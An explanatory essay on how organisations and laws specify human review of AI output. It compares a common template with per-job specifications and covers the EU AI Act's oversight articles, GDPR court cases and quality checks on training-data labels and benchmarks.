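# Human review of AI output: one standard process or a separate specification for each job

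## What human review of AI involves and why its standardisation is disputed

In human review of AI, a person checks an AI system's output, before or after it takes effect, and can accept, change or reject it. Companies promise it in their policies, and some laws require it, including the EU's AI Act for systems it classes as high-risk. Many writers use the broader term "human oversight", which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as any deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. This includes developers who track changes in a model's accuracy over months, as well as a radiologist who corrects a single report. Human review is the part of oversight in which someone checks particular outputs.

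An imaginary health company uses AI to label training data for its own models, flag suspicious scans, remove abusive posts from its patient forum, and write the monthly reports that managers use to plan staffing. The only line in its AI policy about checking this work is "a human reviews the output". That may well be true, but it leaves open whether the human is a radiologist or a temp, whether she sees the scan or only the AI's score, whether she has ten minutes or ten seconds, and whom she asks when she is unsure.

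Real policies often look like this. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, opens with almost the same sentence and lists AI policies, vendor responses, risk assessments and contracts as places where it appears. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models, the systems behind chatbots. They found that researchers also repeatedly invoke human oversight without stating who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it.

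### The four review settings

Four choices turn the one-line policy into a process. Together they are the review settings.

| Setting | What it fixes | Example from the health company |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer qualification | The knowledge, training, licence and authority a reviewer must have | Only a licensed radiologist may overrule the AI on a scan |
| Evidence standard | What the reviewer must examine, and how sure she must be, before she accepts or rejects an output | The reviewer of a monthly report traces every figure to its source table |
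| Escalation route | Who receives a case that the first reviewer cannot or may not settle | A moderator who cannot tell a threat from a joke sends the post to the safety lead |
| Turnaround | The time allowed between a case reaching review and a decision | A moderator rules on each removed post within 24 hours |

Authority is part of a reviewer's qualification because expertise is useless without it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

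Escalation also has to cover disagreements between two reviewers. When a further reviewer or a panel settles the disagreement, this is called adjudication. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a documented tie-breaker for these cases, with senior management as the final stage.

### Which outputs reach a person

The settings govern what happens once a case reaches a reviewer, but somebody also has to decide which cases to send. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends on this routing as well as on appointing competent reviewers. Its experiment, however, covered one task and one model and did not observe any reviewer's decisions.

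Reviewing every item before release is the only arrangement that gives a person the chance to stop every error before it does harm, but it takes a lot of attention. A reviewer with an eight-hour day and 960 outputs has 30 seconds for each. If software flags 96 of them and she reads only those, she has five minutes for each, but 864 outputs go out unread. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defends this selective review on the grounds that, with a fixed number of reviewers, checking everything reduces the scrutiny each case gets. It acknowledges that neither review depth nor the number of missed defects was measured, and calls the benefit a design claim.

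A reviewer who sees only flagged items cannot catch errors that the software fails to flag. She also has to review false alarms, which increase with the number of actions the software checks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a hundred harmless actions produce one false alarm on average, and a million produce 10,000.

A sample audit is a check on a random selection of outputs to estimate the error rate of the whole. Suppose the health company's system has labelled 10,000 images, and a specialist checks 100 of them and finds four wrong. The best estimate is that about 400 labels in the batch are wrong, although with such a small sample the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The audit gives the company an estimate for the whole batch, but it corrects only the four errors the specialist found.

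Review on appeal starts only when somebody complains. UK data protection law provides for it when a machine alone makes a significant decision. The draft guidance in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists human intervention and the chance to contest a decision among the safeguards. Review on appeal takes little work when few people complain, but people have less reason to appeal if they don't know that a machine decided their case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that many may not know.

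The health company might well use all four, and its policy would describe each truthfully. But approval in advance can prevent harm, while a later check can only detect or repair it, and the Mondaq article objects to calling both "human review".

Two other terms, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", are common in this literature. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) takes its definitions of them from 2019 EU guidelines. A human in the loop takes an active part in the system's decisions, as when a researcher confirms each patient whom an AI has picked for a clinical trial. A human on the loop supervises while the system runs by itself, and steps in when needed, as when software processes reports of non-serious side effects and staff take over the ones it cannot interpret. Someone who reviews flagged items is therefore in the loop for those items and on the loop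 for the stream as a whole.

People use both phrases loosely, however. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a reference page on trustworthy AI, defines human-in-the-loop as the capability to intervene in every decision, and a person can have that capability without ever using it. Neither phrase specifies any of the four settings.

### Automation bias, and review that exists only on paper

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. A reviewer with this bias signs off on the output without protecting anyone from its errors. (The section on breast screening describes experiments that measure the bias.) The EDPS cites the police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a tool called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. This does not by itself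 show automation bias, because officers would also follow a tool that was usually right. Stronger evidence would come from cases in which the tool was wrong and the officers had reason to see it.

Financial auditors have long distinguished between a control's design and its operation, and the distinction is useful here. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies in the United States. Under its standard *AS 2201*, auditors test design by asking whether a control would prevent or detect material errors if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. They test operation by finding out whether staff do carry it out that way and have that authority and competence. The standard ranks the methods for finding this out from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing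 the control again. Asking alone is never sufficient evidence that a control works.

By this measure, the policy "a human reviews the output" fails as written because it prescribes nothing that an auditor could compare with practice. A better policy can still fail in operation. The Mondaq article gives the example of a reviewer who has full authority to reject an output but must clear several hundred items by evening. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "fictional human oversight" and recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge independently. One such test places known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases to measure how often reviewers catch them.

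Regulators do not count nominal review as human involvement. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". The UK's ICO likewise counts a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, even if a person signed it.

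### The case for a common template

A common template is one review process that applies to every use of AI in an organisation or under a law. The first argument for it is that it makes records comparable. If the health company's four teams each write their own rules, the forum team may log every removal that a moderator reversed while the reports team logs nothing, and nobody can tell which system needs attention. With a common template, an auditor can also use one test plan, new reviewers can take the same course on automation bias, and the company pays to design the process only once.

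Another argument against letting teams write their own review rules is that a team has a reason to write weak ones, since strict review takes more staff hours and can make the team miss deadlines.

Supporters of a standard process usually cite the UK regulator's audit toolkit. In *Human review*, the ICO suggests that organisations create standardised review procedures, with guidelines, checklists and protocols, so that assessments of AI decisions are consistent and accurate. It is doubtful how strongly this supports a single process, because the suggestion appears under "options to consider", whereas the toolkit's list of ways to meet the ICO's expectations includes regular assessments of where human review is most appropriate. The suggestion also does not specify one procedure for all systems, so a hospital could standardise how its radiologists check scans and give its forum moderators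 entirely different rules.

The EDPS goes further. Most of the first part of its checklist is written to apply to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect individuals, and it covers training, escalation, appeals and metrics such as how often reviewers override the system. The law firm DLA Piper considers the document useful well beyond the EU institutions the EDPS wrote it for.

There is some evidence that organisations do badly when left to themselves. The ICO (2026), in a draft impact assessment, reports "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". It also spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about automated recruitment and, according to an article on the legal directory Chambers, concluded that many employers who automate hiring are probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. Thirty employers are not enough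 to estimate a rate for the whole economy. The finding both supports and weakens the case for a template, because an employer who does not know that software is making the decision will not think to apply one.

### The case for job specifications

A job specification is a set of review settings written for one use of AI. Its defenders argue that the jobs have little in common. At the health company, a wrong training label may teach a model to repeat the mistake, but it does no immediate harm, so label review can wait until next week. A missed bleed on a head scan can kill a patient within hours. The reviewers also need different knowledge. A moderator needs to know slang and the forum's rules, neither of which would help her review a scan.

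In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan use "loop" to mean the part of a system's operation whose risk needs reducing. They argue that a single organisation will probably use several AI tools and so must define several loops, each with its own human expertise.

The organisation's reason for wanting oversight determines who should do it. Reviewers must know the subject matter if the aim is accuracy, how the AI works if it is transparency, and the relevant rules if it is legal compliance. A customer service chatbot would need experienced service staff with the power to step in over refunds, and a tool that screens job applications would need people with recruiting experience.

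They argue that some AI systems should have no continuous human reviewer. A chatbot that helps people find a form needs only periodic checks, since a user who lands on the wrong page can easily be redirected, but one that approves reimbursements may need a person. In software that sharpens photographs by objective criteria, they add, constant human intervention would probably introduce more errors than it removed. If they are right, a standard template that required a continuous reviewer in every system would make some systems worse.

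The IAPP article gives examples but no measurements, so the claim about photographs is plausible but untested. Job specifications also need to be kept up to date. The EDPS wants organisations to reassess their oversight protocol whenever they update the system, and a company with forty AI tools would have forty protocols to reassess. The concern that teams will set themselves lenient requirements also applies fully here, unless someone outside the team approves the specification.

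### The same questions or the same answers

Much of this dispute conflates two questions that can have different answers. One is whether the same points should be decided for every job: who reviews the output, what evidence they use, how they escalate a case, and how quickly they must respond. The other is whether those decisions should be identical across jobs, so that the forum post and the head scan both get, say, one trained reviewer and a decision within a day.

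Gaube and colleagues drew up a single template with fields for the task, the AI system, the people who oversee it, their authority and how they intervene. They filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The team concluded that the template generalises but that its implementation has to reflect context, such as regulation and the maturity of the technology. This is encouraging, but the people who designed the template also tested it, and although it helped experts think, that does not show that it improves review.

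The opposing sides disagree less about standardisation than their slogans suggest. Dinstein and Kim ask the same question about every system, namely where it makes decisions with financial, legal or health consequences. Kandikatla and Radeljić propose one repeatable process whose outcome varies with risk. The EDPS has a broad checklist, but it wants oversight tailored to context and proportionate to risk.

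Asking every team the same questions still has drawbacks. A form written for decisions about individuals has a field for appeals, and a team that checks training labels has nothing useful to put there. A team can also fill in every field with vague answers, such as "any employee" under qualification and "as needed" under turnaround.

Common answers would rule that out, and a few look harmless in any job, such as a rule that no reviewer is penalised for overriding the machine. Fixed numbers are harder to apply to every job. The EDPS checklist includes a defined rate for sampling decision logs and offers 10% as an example. For a system that makes a million decisions a year, a 10% sample is 100,000 logs, far more than anyone needs to estimate an overall error rate. For a system that makes fifty, it is five logs, and if fifteen of the fifty decisions were wrong, a random sample of five would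 miss all of them about 15% of the time.

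## General rules and templates: the EU AI Act and the standards written for it

The EU's AI Act is the most developed attempt at a common template for human review, and it contains almost no fixed numbers. One article on human oversight covers every AI system the Act classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) lists education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the fields where such systems are used. At the imaginary health company, the high-risk class would probably include the tool that flags suspicious scans but not the forum filter or the monthly staffing reports, so the Act would leave much of the company's AI without an oversight rule.

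The Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them. If the health company buys its scan tool, the software maker is the provider and the health company is the deployer. Article 14 covers what the provider must make possible, and Article 26 what the deployer must then do.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as amended in July 2026. Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

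1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene while the system is running, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

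For the scan tool, the first ability might require a manual that states how often the software misses small bleeds. The third requires the radiologist to know whether a score of 80 means that 80% of such scans show a bleed, or only that this scan looks more suspicious than one that scored 70. The fourth requires the software to let her enter a different finding and to send the ward her finding instead of its own.

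In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) interprets the article as requiring only that a human be able to override, not that one be present.

Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item on the list, because a radiologist can know about the bias and still follow a wrong score. Bauer cites a randomised crossover study from 2023 in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. We cannot tell from this share whether the clinicians made more or fewer errors overall with the AI, but it suggests that a provider who only warns users about the bias has not dealt with it.

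The five abilities are the same for a hiring tool and a scan tool, but the measures that support them may differ, because paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build the measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Article 14 therefore partly defines the reviewer's qualification. She must know the system well enough to interpret its outputs and have the means to reject them. The article does not specify what she must examine before accepting an output, who receives a case she cannot settle, or how long she has for the review.

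### Whom the deployer must appoint

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't specify a licence, course or length of experience. A hospital could reasonably conclude that only a radiologist may overrule the scan tool, while a careless deployer could decide that a one-hour video is enough training. "Support" could be read to include enough time, which would help the reviewer who has 960 outputs to check in an eight-hour day, but the article gives no figure.

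Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. This is sensible, since a software provider does not know how a hospital staffs its night shift, but it means that most of the review process depends on the deployer's judgement.

According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams often point to an organisation chart and assume that it satisfies the duty to appoint competent overseers. But the chart does not show whether those overseers have any training, have time to review output, or can overrule the software.

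The article sets out an escalation route for faulty systems but not for difficult cases. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the national supervisory authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The route does not cover a radiologist who cannot tell whether a shadow is a bleed, so the hospital must decide which colleague she should call.

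Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control. The logs may let a later reviewer reconstruct what the system did, but they do not determine what the first reviewer must look at.

### Two reviewers for biometric identification

The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing a face in CCTV footage with a database. A false match can send police to the wrong person's home. Article 14(5) bars a deployer from acting on an identification unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act therefore sets both a minimum number of reviewers and a rule for combining their answers, under which a single refusal blocks the action.

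A second reviewer catches more false matches if the two reviewers work "separately" and make independent mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm the same false match once in a hundred. If the second always copies the first, the rate stays at one in ten. Real reviewers would probably fall in between, because a blurry image that misleads one person is likely to mislead another. Requiring both reviewers to confirm a match also means that more true matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects one true match in ten, and their mistakes are again independent, the pair will reject 19% of true matches.

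Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. That saves staff, but an operator who has just run the search may already believe its result. The two-person rule also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do great damage in those fields, so the exemption may weaken the rule where people need it most.

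Under Article 26, police who run such a system on recorded material to search for a particular suspect must request authorisation from a court or a comparable authority beforehand or within 48 hours. This requirement does not apply to the first identification of a suspect from objective facts. The deadline covers only the request, so the two people who check a match can take as long as their employer allows.

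### The new dates and the draft standard

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). For AI embedded in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new timetable covers the sections containing Articles 14 and 26. Providers and deployers already have a softer duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

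Late technical standards contributed to the delay. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists them among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

Standards turn the AI Act's general duties into specifications that a provider can follow. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write one on human oversight. Once the Commission has approved such a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that complies with it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means that an authority that believes the system breaks the law must prove it.

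The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, with public comments due by 7 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC must finish it before the Commission can review it, so following it does not yet give providers a presumption of conformity.

DIN sells the draft, from €105.20, but publishes the table of contents free of charge. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the document is not specific to any sector and is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The headings in DIN's table of contents show which matters those organisations are to address:

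| Group of headings | Topics |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Risk scenarios, reaction timeframe, choice and documentation of measures, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, overload and conflict, review of oversight assignments |
| Types of measure | Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention, continuous monitoring |
| Measures that deployers carry out | Conditions and documentation, limits on residual risk, notifications |
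| Human factors | Awareness of automation bias, testing for automation bias, tools and training material for interpreting outputs |
| Intervention functions | Disregard, override, reverse, move to a safe state |

Several of these topics improve on Article 14, which has no provision on reaction time or overload. The article requires awareness of automation bias, and the draft also has a heading for testing for it. The headings indicate that the draft addresses turnaround and reviewer workload for every system, but not whether it sets a rule on either. A clause entitled "Reaction timeframe", for example, could impose a maximum number of seconds or tell each provider to choose its own limit.

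Only remote biometric identification has its own block, with headings on technical prevention of unreviewed identifications, the review process and its interface, the independence of manual reviewers, documentation, and reviewer competency. So a document for all sectors still contains a separate set of reviewer rules for one job. This supports job specifications less than it seems to, because the drafters were following Article 14(5), which had already singled out that job.

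ISO/IEC 42105, the international counterpart on human oversight, would not by itself confer the presumption of conformity. European bodies can adopt international standards, but the Commission does not accept them automatically. It asked for a new European standard on quality management because the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard, did not match the Act's.

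### A template completed for hiring

The template that Gaube and colleagues developed after a 2025 research seminar has fields for more detail than the Act requires. Of its twelve fields, the first four describe the task, the next four describe the oversight, and the last four cover the overseer's work from monitoring to intervention. An organisation fills in the last eight fields separately for each relevant level of oversight: real-time, systemic (developers or technicians who watch overall performance) and compliance.

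Their hiring example concerns software that scores recorded job interviews. Its developers trained it on 1,000 earlier applicants. The table gives the real-time level.

| Field | What it records | Answer for the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Goals, risks, outcomes | Assess applicants' fit for the job; the main risk is unfairly low scores |
| AI system | Functions, autonomy, known failures | Transcribes each interview and scores fit from 0 to 100%; poor audio can cause errors, especially for non-native English speakers |
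| People | Skills, discretion, duties | A hiring manager decides whom to invite and may ignore the score |
| Organisation | Reporting lines and rules | The manager reports to a group leader; human resources defines the process |
| Oversight task | Purpose, goals, risks | Decide whether the score is adequate for each applicant; with many applicants and little time, errors may slip through |
| Oversight technology | Tools and signals | A tool that warns of transcription errors and poor audio |
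| Oversight personnel | Skills, authority, duties | The same hiring manager |
| Oversight organisation | Coordination and reporting | The manager reports problems to technicians and compliance officers |
| Monitor | Signals and frequency | Check the transcription error rate, the audio and the applicant's accent or dialect |
| Assess risk | How to judge the danger | Consider whether transcription errors make the score inadequate for this applicant |
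| Decide | Rules and records | Use training and discretion; document the decision by reporting it |
| Intervene | Available actions | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |

The other two levels catch problems that the manager cannot. She sees one applicant at a time, so she would hardly notice if scores for non-native speakers fell as a group. A technician compares scores across groups, and compliance officers judge whether the problems others report are matters of fairness. Both the technician and the compliance officers can stop the software.

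The completed form shows a conflict of interest. The manager who checks the score also uses it, and the form makes her responsible for finishing the task quickly. An organisation that saw this on the form might appoint a second reviewer or change her targets.

However, the form leaves out some review settings. It has fields for the reviewer's skills and authority, the signals she examines, the people she reports to and how often monitoring takes place, but none for how long she may spend on a case. The hiring example gives no transcription error rate at which the manager must set the score aside. It leaves the decision largely to her discretion, so two managers could treat the same muffled recording differently and both comply.

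The other examples show why the template does not supply the answers. Air traffic controllers monitor AI predictions continuously and cannot postpone a difficult case, because the aircraft are in flight. In automated insulin delivery, where a device adjusts a diabetic patient's dose, the main overseer is the patient. She needs to compare the device's readings with symptoms such as shakiness or sweating, and she can switch the automation off. A general rule that only licensed professionals may override an AI would exclude her, even though only she can feel those symptoms.

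The co-authors who completed the four trial forms found that detailed answers required people who knew the task, the technology and AI governance. A small firm may find it hard to bring such people together.

The trials left open whether the template improves review, and they did not test whether two teams would describe the same system in the same way. Gaube and colleagues deliberately kept the differences in detail between the forms, and their instructions let users add, change or omit points. This flexibility makes the template useful in a workshop, but an auditor who wanted to compare forty systems would need a stricter version.

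### The data protection test

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and explicit consent. Nominal review does not count as human involvement, so a court can examine what a reviewer actually did, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly about what the system enabled the reviewer to do.

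A dispute between Uber and some of its drivers shows how much reviewers' qualifications can matter. Uber closed the drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. It said employees had reviewed the cases under a procedure that required two of them to agree. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had.

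Uber's procedure thus required two people to confirm a decision, as Article 14(5) does for biometric identification, and it still failed. A second confirmation proves little unless someone can show that at least one of the reviewers was in a position to disagree with the software.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the reach of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Article 22 can still apply when a bank employee makes the final decision, because she may simply be following the score.

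EU guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. This is a clearer standard for evidence than any in Article 14 of the AI Act, although the organisation still has to work out which data are relevant. If the organisation relies on the exception for a contract or consent to make automated decisions, people can demand human intervention and contest the result. The GDPR gives the organisation one month to respond to such a request, or up to three in complex cases. It lets the organisation decide who settles disagreements between reviewers and how long a reviewer spends on each case.

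### Whether general rules make bad systems respectable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight expected of them. Yet the promise of a human check makes it easier for a government agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny.

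The objection is strongest against general rules, because a hospital and a recruitment agency can both record that they have assigned a competent person without finding out whether that person notices errors.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply, in part, that human oversight is only one of its safeguards. Article 14(2) directs oversight particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as risk management, data quality and accuracy. A provider cannot lawfully sell an inaccurate system by promising that someone will watch it. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts that overseers are unreliable, but argues in a 2024 article that institutions can plan for their failures, much as democracies distribute power because they do not fully trust those who hold it.

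Neither reply shows that a particular reviewer can do her job. Bauer doubts that regulators could find out, because they can see that a company appointed and trained someone but not whether she is still capable of overruling the system. He adds that this ability decays when the AI is good, because a reviewer who rarely meets an error gets little practice. His solution is a contract in which the provider pays if its oversight fails, so that only providers with real oversight would sign. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, and he calibrated his model instead of estimating it from data. He knows of no court that has recognised the legal interest his argument depends on.

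He is probably too pessimistic about measurement. The knee study he cites measured how clinicians behaved when the AI was wrong, and a regulator could require similar tests with planted errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive trials of whether oversight works. Measuring the catch rate precisely is expensive. If a hospital plants 20 errors and its reviewers catch 18, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. With 200 errors and 180 catches, the range narrows to between 85% and 94%, but someone has to prepare 200 convincing errors and pay radiologists to read them.

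Some financial regulators also have doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggest that retaining overall accountability is more important. This would address part of Green's complaint if responsibility stayed with senior management instead of falling on a junior reviewer. However, a rule that required only accountability would let the bank choose all four review settings. Executives would have a reason to choose them well, but a customer whose loan the software wrongly refuses would still need someone who can look at her application and reverse the decision.

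## Training and test data: checking labels, preferences and benchmark answers

A labelling mistake causes harm later, when a developer uses the dataset to train or test a model. A wrong answer in a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring method, causes correct work to be marked as a failure, so the developer may misjudge what the model can do. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns systems in use, and labs and their suppliers mostly choose the review settings for data work themselves.

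### One comparison, from labeller to record

Developers train chatbots partly on preference comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and says which is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an open dataset of these comparisons. Scale AI, a data supplier, recruited and managed the labellers for general, science and coding questions, and a company called Translated did the same for the multilingual ones.

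Suppose a user has asked how to treat a mild burn, and a model has written two answers. Three to five labellers, working independently, read the conversation and both answers. Each labeller says which answer is better and how strongly she prefers it, or that neither is valid, and justifies her choice in a sentence or two. If any labeller chooses "neither", the dataset's makers discard the comparison. Otherwise they average the three scores that are closest together and round the result to a whole number.

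Suppose the scores run from −3 (A is much better) to 3 (B is much better), and five labellers give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The three closest scores, 2, 2 and 1, average 1.67, so the accepted record is 2, in favour of B. The scores of the two labellers who preferred A have no effect. They may have been careless, or one of them may have noticed that B recommends putting ice on the burn. Her written reason would mention the ice, but the calculation uses only the scores.

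Comparing labellers' votes with a dataset's final record is not an independent check if those votes produced the record. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) made this comparison on the HelpSteer3 data and found 100% agreement wherever the record was not a tie, but rightly does not count this as an independent check. Its main test withheld one labeller's vote and compared it with the others. The withheld vote agreed with the others more often where their preferences were stronger, but only by 3.65 percentage points.

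Adjudication takes more work than averaging, because somebody has to read the item again. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) used it for 250 physics questions on which a model's answer had failed. Physics PhD students decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault, and they could skip up to 15 questions outside their expertise. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and chose the same label for 140 of them, or 71%. A third review settled the other 56, and in 53 of those the students had disagreed about whether the benchmark was defective. The remaining 54 questions had only one reviewer, because there were too few people. At the same rate of disagreement, a second reviewer would have chosen a different label for about 15 of those.

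### Entrance tests and known answers

*Users as Annotators* (2025) divides quality control into estimating how reliable the labels are and improving them. To estimate reliability, suppliers compare labellers with each other or give them items with known answers, which serve the same purpose as seeded errors. To improve the data, they retrain labellers or throw out weak items. But preferences often have no true answer, so a supplier has to decide whose judgement to use instead.

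*HPSv3* (2025), a project on image preferences, had 20 professional artists label 600 pairs of images, with a convergence rate of 80%. New labellers could start only after matching the artists' choice on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs. Someone who guessed would pass about 0.6% of the time. The test is much less effective at excluding mediocre labellers, since someone who agrees with the artists on 70% of pairs in the long run would still pass about one attempt in four.

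Between 9 and 19 people then compared each pair. The project set no fixed standard for a right answer, because taste is subjective. It trained its model only on pairs where confidence in the labellers' agreement exceeded 95%, which keeps the data clean but means the model learns little from images on which tastes differ.

### What 80% agreement can mean

Suppliers often report how frequently two labellers agree. The trouble with this figure is that two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

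kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Suppose two labellers each decide whether to accept the same 100 items, and they agree on 80.

| | Each accepts half the items | Each accepts 90% of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 40 | 80 |
| Both reject | 40 | 0 |
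| Only one accepts | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.6 | −0.11 |

When two labellers agree on 80 of 100 items, kappa depends on how many items each accepts. If each accepts half, they would both accept a given item 25% of the time by chance and both reject it 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If each accepts 90%, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. In this second case, each labeller rejected ten items, with none in common, so if the review was meant to find bad items, the supplier has received two lists that don't overlap.

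A supplier that required 80% raw agreement would pass both pairs of labellers, while one that required a kappa of 0.6 would pass only the pair that accepted half. But when nearly all the items are good, a kappa threshold can reject reviewers who almost always agree. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when a chatbot should use what it remembers of a user's preferences, one reviewer accepted all 200 pairs of test situations and the other accepted 199. They disagreed only once, yet kappa was 0. On another question the reviewers agreed on 99.25% of 400 judgements, about the same rate, and kappa was 0.985. The two figures together imply that they used the two labels about equally often. On a third question both reviewers gave all 400 items the same label, and kappa was undefined because the formula then divides by zero.

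When a dataset has few faults, careful labelling can fall below a kappa threshold that suits an evenly split task, and careless labelling can still meet a threshold for raw agreement. Neither measure can detect a mistake that both labellers make. Seeded errors are a better test where faults are rare.

### General labellers, physicians and professionals

Some preference comparisons don't require reviewers with professional training. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and admitted anyone whose past work had an approval rate of at least 95%. Three workers judged each pair of chatbot answers, and the majority decided. A high approval rate is some evidence that a worker is careful, because earlier clients were satisfied, but not that the worker has medical knowledge.

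OpenAI needed physicians to build HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for testing chatbots. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries took part, and physicians wrote the rubrics, the lists of criteria for scoring an answer. A general labeller can tell that an answer about chest pain is clear and polite but may not notice that it fails to tell the patient to go to hospital. A rubric turns some of the physician's knowledge into an evidence standard that someone else can apply.

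*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, with requests and files based on real work. The experts who contributed tasks needed at least four years' experience in the relevant occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants qualified.

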